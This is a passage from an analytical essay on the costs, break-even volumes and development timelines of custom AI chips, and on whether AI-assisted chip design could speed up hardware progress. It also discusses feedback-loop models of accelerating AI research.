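The IBS figures are closer to a maximum than an average. Shilov explains that the 2-nanometer estimate is for a fairly large chip developed from scratch by a company with no circuit blocks of its own. In practice, companies reuse old blocks or license them. Estimates for a node also tend to fall over time. *What Does Advanced-Process Chip Design Cost?* (Adrian, 2025) reports that estimates for 16- and 14-nanometer chips fell from about $310 million to $106 million. It also reports that IBS estimated the cost of a 5-nanometer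 chip at $542 million in 2018, so the later figure of $416 million is 23 percent lower. This source is weak, however, because it is a parts vendor's summary.

Many chips cost far less. Achronix, which makes FPGAs, spent $150 million on its first chip, according to Adrian. A Synopsys executive quoted in SemiEngineering's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* put the cost of a new 40- to 65-nanometer chip at $40–50 million if a company starts from scratch. The research firm Semico estimated that the average cost across all nodes was $4.8 million in 2019, according to SemiWiki.

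The high figures are realistic for a large AI accelerator, though. They are close to the $500 million that Reuters's industry sources gave, and Arm puts a 2-nanometer project at $500–700 million, including software. Nvidia probably spends more. If a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, as Dally estimates, and each person-year costs $400,000, the labor alone costs $1.2 billion.

### Labor's share

Sequoia's estimate can be checked against the IBS breakdown. Of the $725 million cost of designing a 2-nanometer chip, about $314 million is for software and $154 million is for verification, which together make up 65 percent. Most of that pays for engineers' time, although verification also needs emulators and software licenses.

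Another check is to add up the costs of a plausible project. Suppose a 3-nanometer accelerator takes 500 person-years of chip engineering and 150 of software work, at $400,000 per person-year. Anthropic has advertised salaries of $320,000 to $485,000 for its chip engineers, according to 卜 in *Anthropic确认组建自研AI芯片团队，采用“多芯片”策略支撑Claude扩张*.

Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, say chip companies without factories spend $80,000–150,000 per engineer each year on tools, licensed blocks and verification. At $120,000 per person-year, these expenses come to $60 million for the project's 500 person-years. The project also needs two mask sets because it has one full respin.

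| Item | Today | With free labor |
|---|---|---|
| Chip engineers | $200 million | – |
| Software engineers | $60 million | – |
| Design software and emulators | $40 million | $40 million |
| Licensed circuit blocks | $20 million | $20 million |
| Two mask sets | $80 million | $80 million |
| Prototype wafers, packages and tests | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | $420 million | $160 million |

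Labor makes up 62 percent of this total. The staffing figures are guesses, but labor's share would still be 50 percent with half as many engineers, and 70 percent with twice as many. Sequoia's range therefore looks reasonable for a large accelerator.

Labor makes up a much smaller share of the cost of a simple design. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) modeled the cost of a neural network chip that repeats one small block across the die. At 16 nanometers, its one-time development cost (NRE) was $8.6 million, and masks made up 66 percent of that. The paper's inputs imply that engineers cost only about $1 million, or 12 percent. Labor's share was lower mainly because the design needed so few people, though the paper also used 2016 prices and salaries of around $100,000.

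Free labor could also make design software more expensive. Vendors increasingly charge by use, and Kundojjala and colleagues say AI features can raise a project's use three- to fivefold. Cadence also plans to sell AI agents priced like additional engineers. If the cost of design software and emulators tripled, the NRE with free labor would be $240 million instead of $160 million.

### The break-even volume

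A custom chip pays for itself when the saving on each chip, multiplied by the number of chips, exceeds the NRE:

break-even volume = NRE / saving per chip

Suppose a company can buy a GPU for $20,000 or make a custom chip that does the same work for $10,000. At today's non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost of $420 million, it needs 42,000 chips to break even. If labor were free, it would need 16,000, or 24,000 if the cost of design software also tripled.

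Khazraee and colleagues use a rule of thumb that avoids counting chips. A custom chip at least breaks even if it halves the cost of a computation on which the company would otherwise spend more than twice the NRE. More generally, if the company would spend C on GPUs and the custom chip makes the work k times cheaper, it saves C × (1 − 1/k), so it breaks even when

C = NRE × k / (k − 1)

When k is 2, this gives $840 million of GPU spending at today's NRE, or $320 million if design labor were free. But a k of 2 means halving the cost of computing, which is ambitious. Microsoft reports a 30 percent advantage in performance per dollar for Maia 200. At that level, the company would have to be spending $1.8 billion today, or about $700 million with free design labor. Even with free design labor, only companies with very large computing bills could justify a leading-edge accelerator.

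GPUs also improve while the company is developing its chip. If performance per dollar keeps growing at Epoch AI's estimate of 30 percent a year, the performance of today's $20,000 GPU will cost $11,800 after two years, so the custom chip would save $1,800 instead of $10,000.

| When the custom chip arrives | Break-even volume today | With free labor |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 42,000 | 16,000 |
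| After one year | 78,000 | 30,000 |
| After two years | 229,000 | 87,000 |

In this example, finishing a year sooner lowers the break-even volume slightly more than eliminating all labor costs does. Doing both lowers it from 229,000 to 30,000. The real effect of delay is probably smaller, because designers plan for the GPUs they expect to compete with, and shortages can keep GPU prices high. No company can achieve the first row's timing, since making masks, processing wafers and packaging chips alone take most of a year.

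Once labor is free, masks make up half the remaining cost. Avoiding the respin would save another $40 million and lower the break-even volume from 16,000 to 12,000 in the immediate case. A company that needs only a few hundred chips could avoid masks by using an FPGA, as Architect Labs did for Redwood, but an FPGA is slower and uses more power than a custom chip.

### The case for older nodes

A company can also lower its NRE by choosing an older process node. Khazraee and colleagues reported that a mask set cost $65,000 at 250 nanometers, $1.25 million at 40 and $5.7 million at 16. Licensed blocks for fast connections also cost much more on newer nodes, while most labor costs changed little.

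The best node therefore depends on how much computing the chip will replace. For the neural network chip, 40 nanometers was the cheapest choice for a company that would otherwise spend between $3 million and $326 million on GPUs. Moving from 28 to 16 nanometers added $4.3 million to the NRE and saved only $1.51 for every $1,000 of GPU spending, so it paid off only if that spending exceeded about $2.9 billion.

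These results no longer apply to AI data centers. The 40-nanometer chip used about 1/44 as much power as Nvidia's K20X for the same work, but Nvidia's B200 has 1,250 times the K20X's peak performance per watt, so a 40-nanometer chip would use far too much power today.

The argument still holds for chips that don't have to compete with the latest GPUs, and free labor would strengthen it. Without labor costs, the neural network chip's NRE would fall by about a quarter at 40 nanometers but by only an eighth at 16, because masks and licensed blocks dominate the cost on the newer node.

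### Signs of growth

Nobody publishes a full count of AI chip projects, and there are no public tapeout totals for Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Their announcements give a minimum count. Meta described four chips in March 2026, and Microsoft has announced three since 2023. According to Sequoia, Google has used AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges blocks on a die, in four generations of its TPU. Amazon's design unit has reportedly increased its tapeouts.

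Sales of design software provide indirect evidence. Kundojjala and colleagues report that companies that build whole systems, such as cloud providers and carmakers, now account for 45 percent of demand at Cadence, up from 40 percent two years earlier. Customers had used Cadence's AI layout tool in more than 1,000 tapeouts by early 2025, up from 180 two years before, but that mostly shows existing customers adopting the tool. Cadence gained 36 new customers for its full set of digital design tools in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Some may have switched from a competitor, so the figures are a poor count of new chip designers, but they don't suggest a sudden increase in companies designing chips.

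Past predictions that high costs would restrict chip design to a few companies were wrong. When cost forecasts for leading-edge chips reached $300 million, Sperling (2014) found that companies were containing their costs much better than expected. According to a post on SemiWiki's forum, people said that only seven companies could afford 7-nanometer chips, but TSMC then had a record number of tapeouts. The post argues that companies selling whole systems can afford expensive chips because they earn much more from the final product. If so, cheaper design will matter less to them than to smaller companies.

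Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was building a team to design custom chips for its Claude models, while continuing to use hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It gave no timeline, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) describes a posting for a job training Claude to verify chip designs, especially with formal methods.

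Anthropic's chip team had 15 people by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026). Its engineers reportedly thought Claude could make chip design faster than it is at Nvidia or AMD, but they were comparing estimates, not measured times from similar projects. The team's small size isn't good evidence that AI has replaced chip designers either, because OpenAI's team, which had Broadcom's help, was almost as small a few months before it began writing RTL for Jalapeño.

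Companies without a design team can also hire Broadcom, Marvell, Alchip or GUC to turn their plans into finished chips. Digital Today reports that South Korean design houses are raising more money and winning larger contracts as AI chips become harder to produce. Ricursive wants to go further and make its customers "designless" by turning their ideas into designs that a factory can make. A small company would then not need to hire engineers, but it would still have to pay for masks and find a factory with capacity.

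### Obstacles to a boom

Manufacturing capacity is the most immediate obstacle. The 16,000 accelerators in the example are about 1 percent of the 1.63 million Rubin units that Nomura expects from Nvidia this year. TSMC and the memory makers are already sold out and have little reason to prioritize such a small buyer.

A small company could buy its chips through a partner with reserved capacity, such as Broadcom. If the partner took a profit of $3,000 per chip, the saving per chip would fall from $10,000 to $7,000, and the break-even volume with free design labor would rise from 16,000 to 23,000 chips. A design could avoid the HBM shortage by storing the model in on-chip memory, as Groq's did, but a large model then needs hundreds of chips.

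If a small company gets scarce wafers and HBM, its chip adds to the world's computing power only when it does more work with them than the chip it displaces would have. A specialized chip can do this, for example by leaving out circuits that the company's models never use.

Software is less of an obstacle to specialized chips than it used to be, especially for a company that runs only a few models. Thirty engineers writing and updating a new chip's kernels and compiler for four years would cost $48 million at $400,000 a year each, but AI agents can now do much of this work.

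Changes in AI models are a harder problem. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the chip will still suit the company's models when it arrives, and that otherwise it will be useless. The company needs 16,000/0.6, or about 27,000, chips to break even on average. If it had bought GPUs, it could have used them for the new models. Faster design reduces the risk that the chip will be useless when it arrives, but cheaper design only reduces the loss if it is.

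SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* points out that specialization also limits itself, because it divides demand among more designs and leaves each with fewer chips to cover its fixed costs. This matters least to the largest buyers. An NRE of $420 million comes to only about $840 per chip when spread over the nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon installed for Anthropic, so free labor would hardly affect Amazon's decision to make its own chip.

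If labor were free, however, such a company could find a second version worthwhile. If it used a more specialized chip for half of a 500,000-chip fleet, the new design would have to save $1,680 per chip, or 17 percent of the cost of a $10,000 chip, to cover a $420 million NRE. With free labor, it would have to save only $640, or about 6 percent. Cheaper design is therefore likely to lead existing accelerator makers to produce more variants before it brings many new companies into the market. Existing makers could still decide that a single flexible chip is better, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño.

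Smaller companies have better prospects in edge devices, such as cameras, cars and appliances that run AI models themselves. Chips for these devices can use older nodes and don't need HBM or CoWoS. Suppose a 28-nanometer chip costs $40 million to develop and saves $4 per device. The company must sell 10 million devices to break even. If labor is 70 percent of that development cost and becomes free, the company needs to sell only 3 million. Custom chips could then make financial sense for many more products, but they would add almost nothing to the computing power in AI data centers.

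## Calculating the overall speedup

Each chip has to go from planning to full production, no matter how many chips a company designs. The stage times given earlier add up to about 54 months for a leading-edge accelerator that needs one respin.

| Stage | Months | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and architecture | 6 | 3–9 |
| First RTL to tapeout | 17 | 12–21 |
| Masks, wafers and packaging | 8 | 7–10 |
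| Bring-up, qualification and system integration | 6 | 3–12 |
| One respin | 8 | 6 if metal-only, 10 if full |
| Ramp | 9 | 6–12 |
| Total | 54 | |

Most of these figures are near the middle of their ranges. The six months for bring-up and integration is a little low because engineers can do some of that work while the factory makes the revised chip. For the same reason, the table allows for one respin, although the 2026 survey implied an average of about 1.6. The total is at the top of SemiWiki's range of three to four and a half years for chips in general.

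Everything before tapeout takes 23 months, or 43 percent of the total, and everything after it takes 31.

| Change | New total in months | Months saved | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL to tapeout in 9 months, like Jalapeño | 46 | 8 | 1.2 |
| No respin | 46 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Concept to tapeout in 12 months, like Jalapeño | 43 | 11 | 1.3 |
| All work before tapeout cut by two thirds | 39 | 15 | 1.4 |
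| Instant design | 31 | 23 | 1.7 |
| Instant design and no respin | 23 | 31 | 2.3 |

Avoiding the respin saves as much time as matching the nine months that OpenAI reported for Jalapeño.

If a company says AI cut its design time by two thirds, the effect on the whole project depends on what "design" means. If it means everything before tapeout, the project becomes 1.4 times as fast. If it means the time from first RTL to tapeout, the figure is 1.3. If it means only writing RTL, the company may save no time, because verification runs alongside and may take as long as before.

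The result depends most on how long design took before AI. Cutting design to 12 months makes the project only 1.07 times as fast if design used to take 15 months, the bottom of the range, but 1.4 times as fast if it took 30. The length of the later stages matters less. With 12-month design, the speedup is 1.3 if the later stages take 22 months in total, with each at the bottom of its range, and 1.2 if they take 44, with each at the top.

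The later stages matter more for the upper limit. Instant design makes the project 2.0 times as fast if the later stages take 22 months and 1.5 times as fast if they take 44. Under optimistic assumptions of 24 months before tapeout and only 17 after it, cutting design to nine months would make the project 41/26 = 1.6 times as fast, and instant design would make it 41/17 = 2.4 times as fast. But 17 months allows only 5 for manufacture, 6 for bring-up and a respin, and 6 for qualification and ramp. Jalapeño, which has a rushed schedule, will need about 25 months from tapeout to its highest output if production goes to plan.

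Wang gets similar results from different assumptions. In three scenarios for roughly 2027 to 2031, the path to a qualified chip becomes 1.16, 1.47 or 2.0 times as fast. In the middle scenario, specification and RTL work speeds up fourfold, verification twofold and physical design by a quarter, while manufacturing gets only 3 percent faster. Wang chose these inputs for illustration, not as a forecast. The scenarios also end before the ramp, so work before tapeout makes up 70 percent of the time instead of 43 percent.

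Chen forecasts that development could take a third as long, which would be 18 months instead of 54. Even if design were instant and the chip needed no respin, development would still take 23 months, so reaching 18 would also require cutting a total of five months from manufacturing, lab testing and the ramp.

### Overlapping generations

A company whose projects run 1.4 times as fast doesn't necessarily improve its chips 1.4 times as fast, because it has several projects under way at once.

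Suppose a company starts a new chip every January and each one takes 54 months. It has four or five projects running at any time and releases one chip a year. In 2027 it starts using AI agents that cut the work before tapeout by two thirds, so new projects take 39 months. The chip it started in January 2026 is due in July 2030, but the one it starts in January 2027 is due three months earlier, in April 2030. The company would probably drop the older chip. After that, it again releases one chip a year, each 15 months earlier than on the old schedule.

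The rate of progress is the improvement from one chip to the next divided by the time between them. In this example, neither has changed.

Chip generations follow one another so closely that buyers can move to a better chip within months, even though each chip takes years to develop. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, customers spent about $6 billion on Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the second quarter of 2025, $16 billion on the GB200 and $9 billion on the GB300. Two quarters later, they spent $32 billion on the GB300 and almost nothing on the H100 and H200.

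Cheap design labor could let the company start a project every six months instead of every year. If the technology available to its designers improves at the same pace, each chip will improve less on the previous one than the yearly chips did. The company still gains a little, because its newest chip will be three months old on average instead of six. At an improvement rate of 40 percent a year, that three-month difference is a gain of about 9 percent.

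Shorter projects do raise the rate of progress when engineers need to learn from one chip before they can design the next. OpenAI was well into developing its second-generation chip before it deployed the first, so the second design can't draw on much experience of using the first chip day to day. If projects were shorter, engineers could apply the lessons from each chip to a later design sooner.

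### What earlier arrival is worth

If chips improve by a share g each year, getting each one m months sooner means that at any given date the newest chip is better by a factor of

gain = (1 + g)^(m/12)

At 40 percent a year, a 15-month lead gives a gain of 1.4^1.25, or about 1.5 times. The gain is one-time because the company stays 15 months ahead of its old schedule but doesn't get further ahead.

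The earlier estimate of 40 percent is for performance per watt. The latest figure for performance per dollar is higher, with Epoch AI finding that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023 (90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent). At 49 percent a year, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.6 in 15 months, with a range of 1.5 to 1.9 across the confidence interval.

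Epoch AI's measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the length of its numbers doesn't count as a gain. This excludes the largest single source of Nvidia's past gains. Over a longer period, performance per dollar also grew about 49 percent a year. The GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did nine years earlier, in 2016, although that includes the one-time jump from the matrix instructions Nvidia introduced in 2017.

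Performance per dollar improved in spurts, growing by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as customers switched to Blackwell. A chip that arrives 15 months early is worth much more if it starts one of these jumps than if it arrives between them.

A dollar can also buy more performance if the seller takes less profit. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. However, the TPU figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. Cheap design could help more companies avoid that margin by making their own chips, which would be another one-time gain.

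The 1.5-fold estimate is probably too high, because faster design doesn't bring new process nodes sooner. A chip that arrives 15 months earlier has to use the node available then. Nodes have recently improved energy efficiency by about 11 percent a year. Taking that out of the 40 percent annual improvement leaves 1.40/1.11 = 1.26, or 26 percent a year. At that rate, 15 months of progress amounts to a 1.3-fold improvement. New generations of HBM don't arrive sooner either, so the true figure is lower still.

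The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A one-time gain of 1.3 to 1.5 times equals about 3.5 to 5.5 months of that growth. Performance per dollar grows only 1.49-fold a year, so the remaining factor of about 1.7 comes mainly from customers spending more.

The buyer also needs somewhere to put the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. If a company has planned a data center for a chip due in 2030 and the chip is ready 15 months early, the company will have to find other space or wait.

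### Better designs and fixed capacity

AI can also make each chip better. Suppose agents find a 14 percent improvement across a whole system, which is much more than anyone has reported so far. Multiplying this by the 1.3-fold gain from earlier arrival gives an overall speedup of about 1.5 times (1.3 × 1.14).

To raise the rate of progress, the agents would have to find new improvements every year. An extra 5 percent a year would raise the annual rate from 40 to 47 percent, and performance would then double every 1.8 years instead of every 2.1. To make progress twice as fast, performance would have to grow by a factor of 1.4^2, or 1.96, each year. The agents would have to improve performance by another 40 percent every year, on top of the gains from engineers, new nodes and new memory.

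All these gains assume that the company can buy as many of the new chips as its budget allows. When the supply of HBM is the limit, the gain depends on how much work a chip does per gigabyte. The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second with 80 gigabytes of HBM, and the GB300 does 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second with 288. By Epoch AI's measure, the GB300 is 3.8 times as fast as the H100, but it uses 3.6 times as much memory, so it does only 5 percent more work per gigabyte. It does 1.9 times as much work per gigabyte as the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and 141 gigabytes of HBM.

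If gigabytes of HBM had limited production, switching from the H100 to the GB300 15 months sooner would therefore have added almost nothing to the industry's total peak arithmetic. The extra memory is still useful, since each GPU can hold a larger model and serve more users at once. But the 1.3-fold and 1.5-fold gains apply in full only to buyers limited by money or power, and buyers short of memory could gain much less.

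### The chip-technology feedback loop

So far the calculation has treated AI's abilities as fixed, but better chips can run more and better AI, which can then design better chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, argue that once AI does the research itself, this loop is probably strong enough to make progress keep speeding up.

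They define chip technology as all the "cognitive research and design work" at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. This is much broader than chip design because it includes research on new process nodes and on the machines inside factories. It excludes building more factories, which they treat as a separate loop.

Their argument depends on r, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles. (A hundred people working for two years count the same as 200 working for one.) If AI does all the research, and better chips increase the amount of AI research in proportion, each doubling of total effort takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. When r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. When r is 4, each takes an eighth as long as the last, and when r is 0.5, each takes 1.4 times as long.

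Davidson and colleagues estimate r for chips in four steps:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Past gains in computing per dollar, counting all inputs to hardware research | About 5 |
| Counting only human thinking, assumed to be 60 percent of the inputs | About 3 |
| Allowing for the more capable AI that better chips can train | About 6 |
| Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find | Perhaps 4 |

They then lower the figure again, without giving a number, because some experts think today's chip technology is close to its limits. They still consider r "comfortably above 1", and put the chance that this loop alone would make progress accelerate at very roughly 65 percent. The chance is 75 percent when they also include AI improving its own software. Neither estimate accounts for obstacles such as regulation, and they call their work a rough research note.

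Only the first figure comes from historical data. The doubling from 3 to 6 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Without that step, the same one-third reduction for harder ideas would leave r at 2.

#### Diminishing returns

Computer hardware is a standard example of a field in which progress gets harder. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that hardware, like agriculture and drug development, has needed more and more research labor to keep improving at the same rate, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says the same of semiconductors. The first paper also notes that better chips already power better chip design tools. That loop hasn't led to runaway progress, perhaps because people have still done most of the work.

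This is compatible with an r of 5. If computing per dollar grows by 40 percent a year and r is 5, total research effort must be growing by about 7 percent a year, since 1.07^5 = 1.40. Companies then need to double total effort every ten years to keep the same pace, but each doubling brings five doublings of computing per dollar. AI research labor could grow much faster than 7 percent a year.

Past returns are less certain to continue. If the historical record includes one-time gains, such as those from shorter number formats, it overstates what future research will bring. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that today's kind of chip could improve about 100-fold, and that new kinds could bring the total to about a millionfold, close to the limit set by the minimum energy that physics requires for ordinary computing. At 40 percent a year, a 100-fold improvement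 would take about 14 years, so the loop could continue for a while, but faster progress would exhaust the possible gains sooner.

#### Physical experiments and delays

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reports that some researchers expect physical processes in hardware research and production to hold back AI progress. This is a stronger objection than diminishing returns, because the estimate of r may not properly account for it.

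When Davidson and colleagues lower r from 5 to 3, they implicitly assume that doubling the thinking always counts as 0.6 of a doubling of all inputs, even if the number of experiments doesn't change. Process development seems to work differently. In the earlier example, eight rounds of test wafers took 168 weeks, and would still take 136 weeks if analysis were instant. Unlimited labor would therefore make the work only 1.2 times as fast, unless better simulation eliminated some rounds.

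The value of r also doesn't measure how soon the gains will arrive. If research effort has been growing by 7 percent a year, one year's work adds about 7 percent to the total so far. Ten times as much research would add 70 percent, and with an r of 3, chip technology would become 1.7^3 = 4.9 times as good in one year. But nobody could buy those chips that year, because the factory would still be making the masks and processing the first wafers.

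Forethought discusses such delays separately and says that fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of new chips would take "many months". That is fair for the time to first samples. But at today's pace, an instantly designed accelerator would need 31 months to reach full volume, and TSMC takes five to seven years to bring a new process node from development to volume production.

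Forethought responds that it expects the fastest parts of the loop to be automated first and to produce better AI, which would then find ways to shorten the slower parts. It also thinks the slowest work, such as basic materials science, contributes less to progress than chip design and ASML's research do.

The first reply is plausible for the time wafers spend waiting between machines, but a foundry that wants much shorter waits may have to buy more machines or change how it uses them, as Rapidus is doing. The second reply helps less, because ASML's research reaches chipmakers only through new machines, which ASML has to build and chipmakers have to install.

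Trammell (2026) makes the objection more precise in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He points out that the usual models assume a company can always speed up research by adding researchers. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make a change and test it before they know what to change next.

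Trammell therefore adds a second limit, the technology for dividing research into parts that people or AI agents can do at the same time. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly, progress accelerates later or settles at a higher, steady rate. An accurate simulator would raise this limit by letting engineers test many changes at once. For chips, emulators and models of the manufacturing process already do some of this, but engineers still must check the results on real wafers.

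Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to explosive progress, and AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. Nobody has measured how quickly the second limit rises in chip design or AI research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields of research that improve one another, with economic growth funding more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. For chips, the main uncertainty is whether it can, since some of those tasks consist of waiting for a machine to finish.

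Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the present. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9 percent, though it has been rising. Their calculation covers research on AI software, where experiments run much faster than in a chip factory.

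The difference in speed also affects which loop matters first. Forethought estimates that training a leading AI model takes about three months. An AI company could therefore train ten models one after another in the 31 months that an instantly designed chip would need to reach full volume. The AI that designs the next generation of chips will therefore depend more on better software, and on chips already in production or on order, than on any chip that AI designs today.
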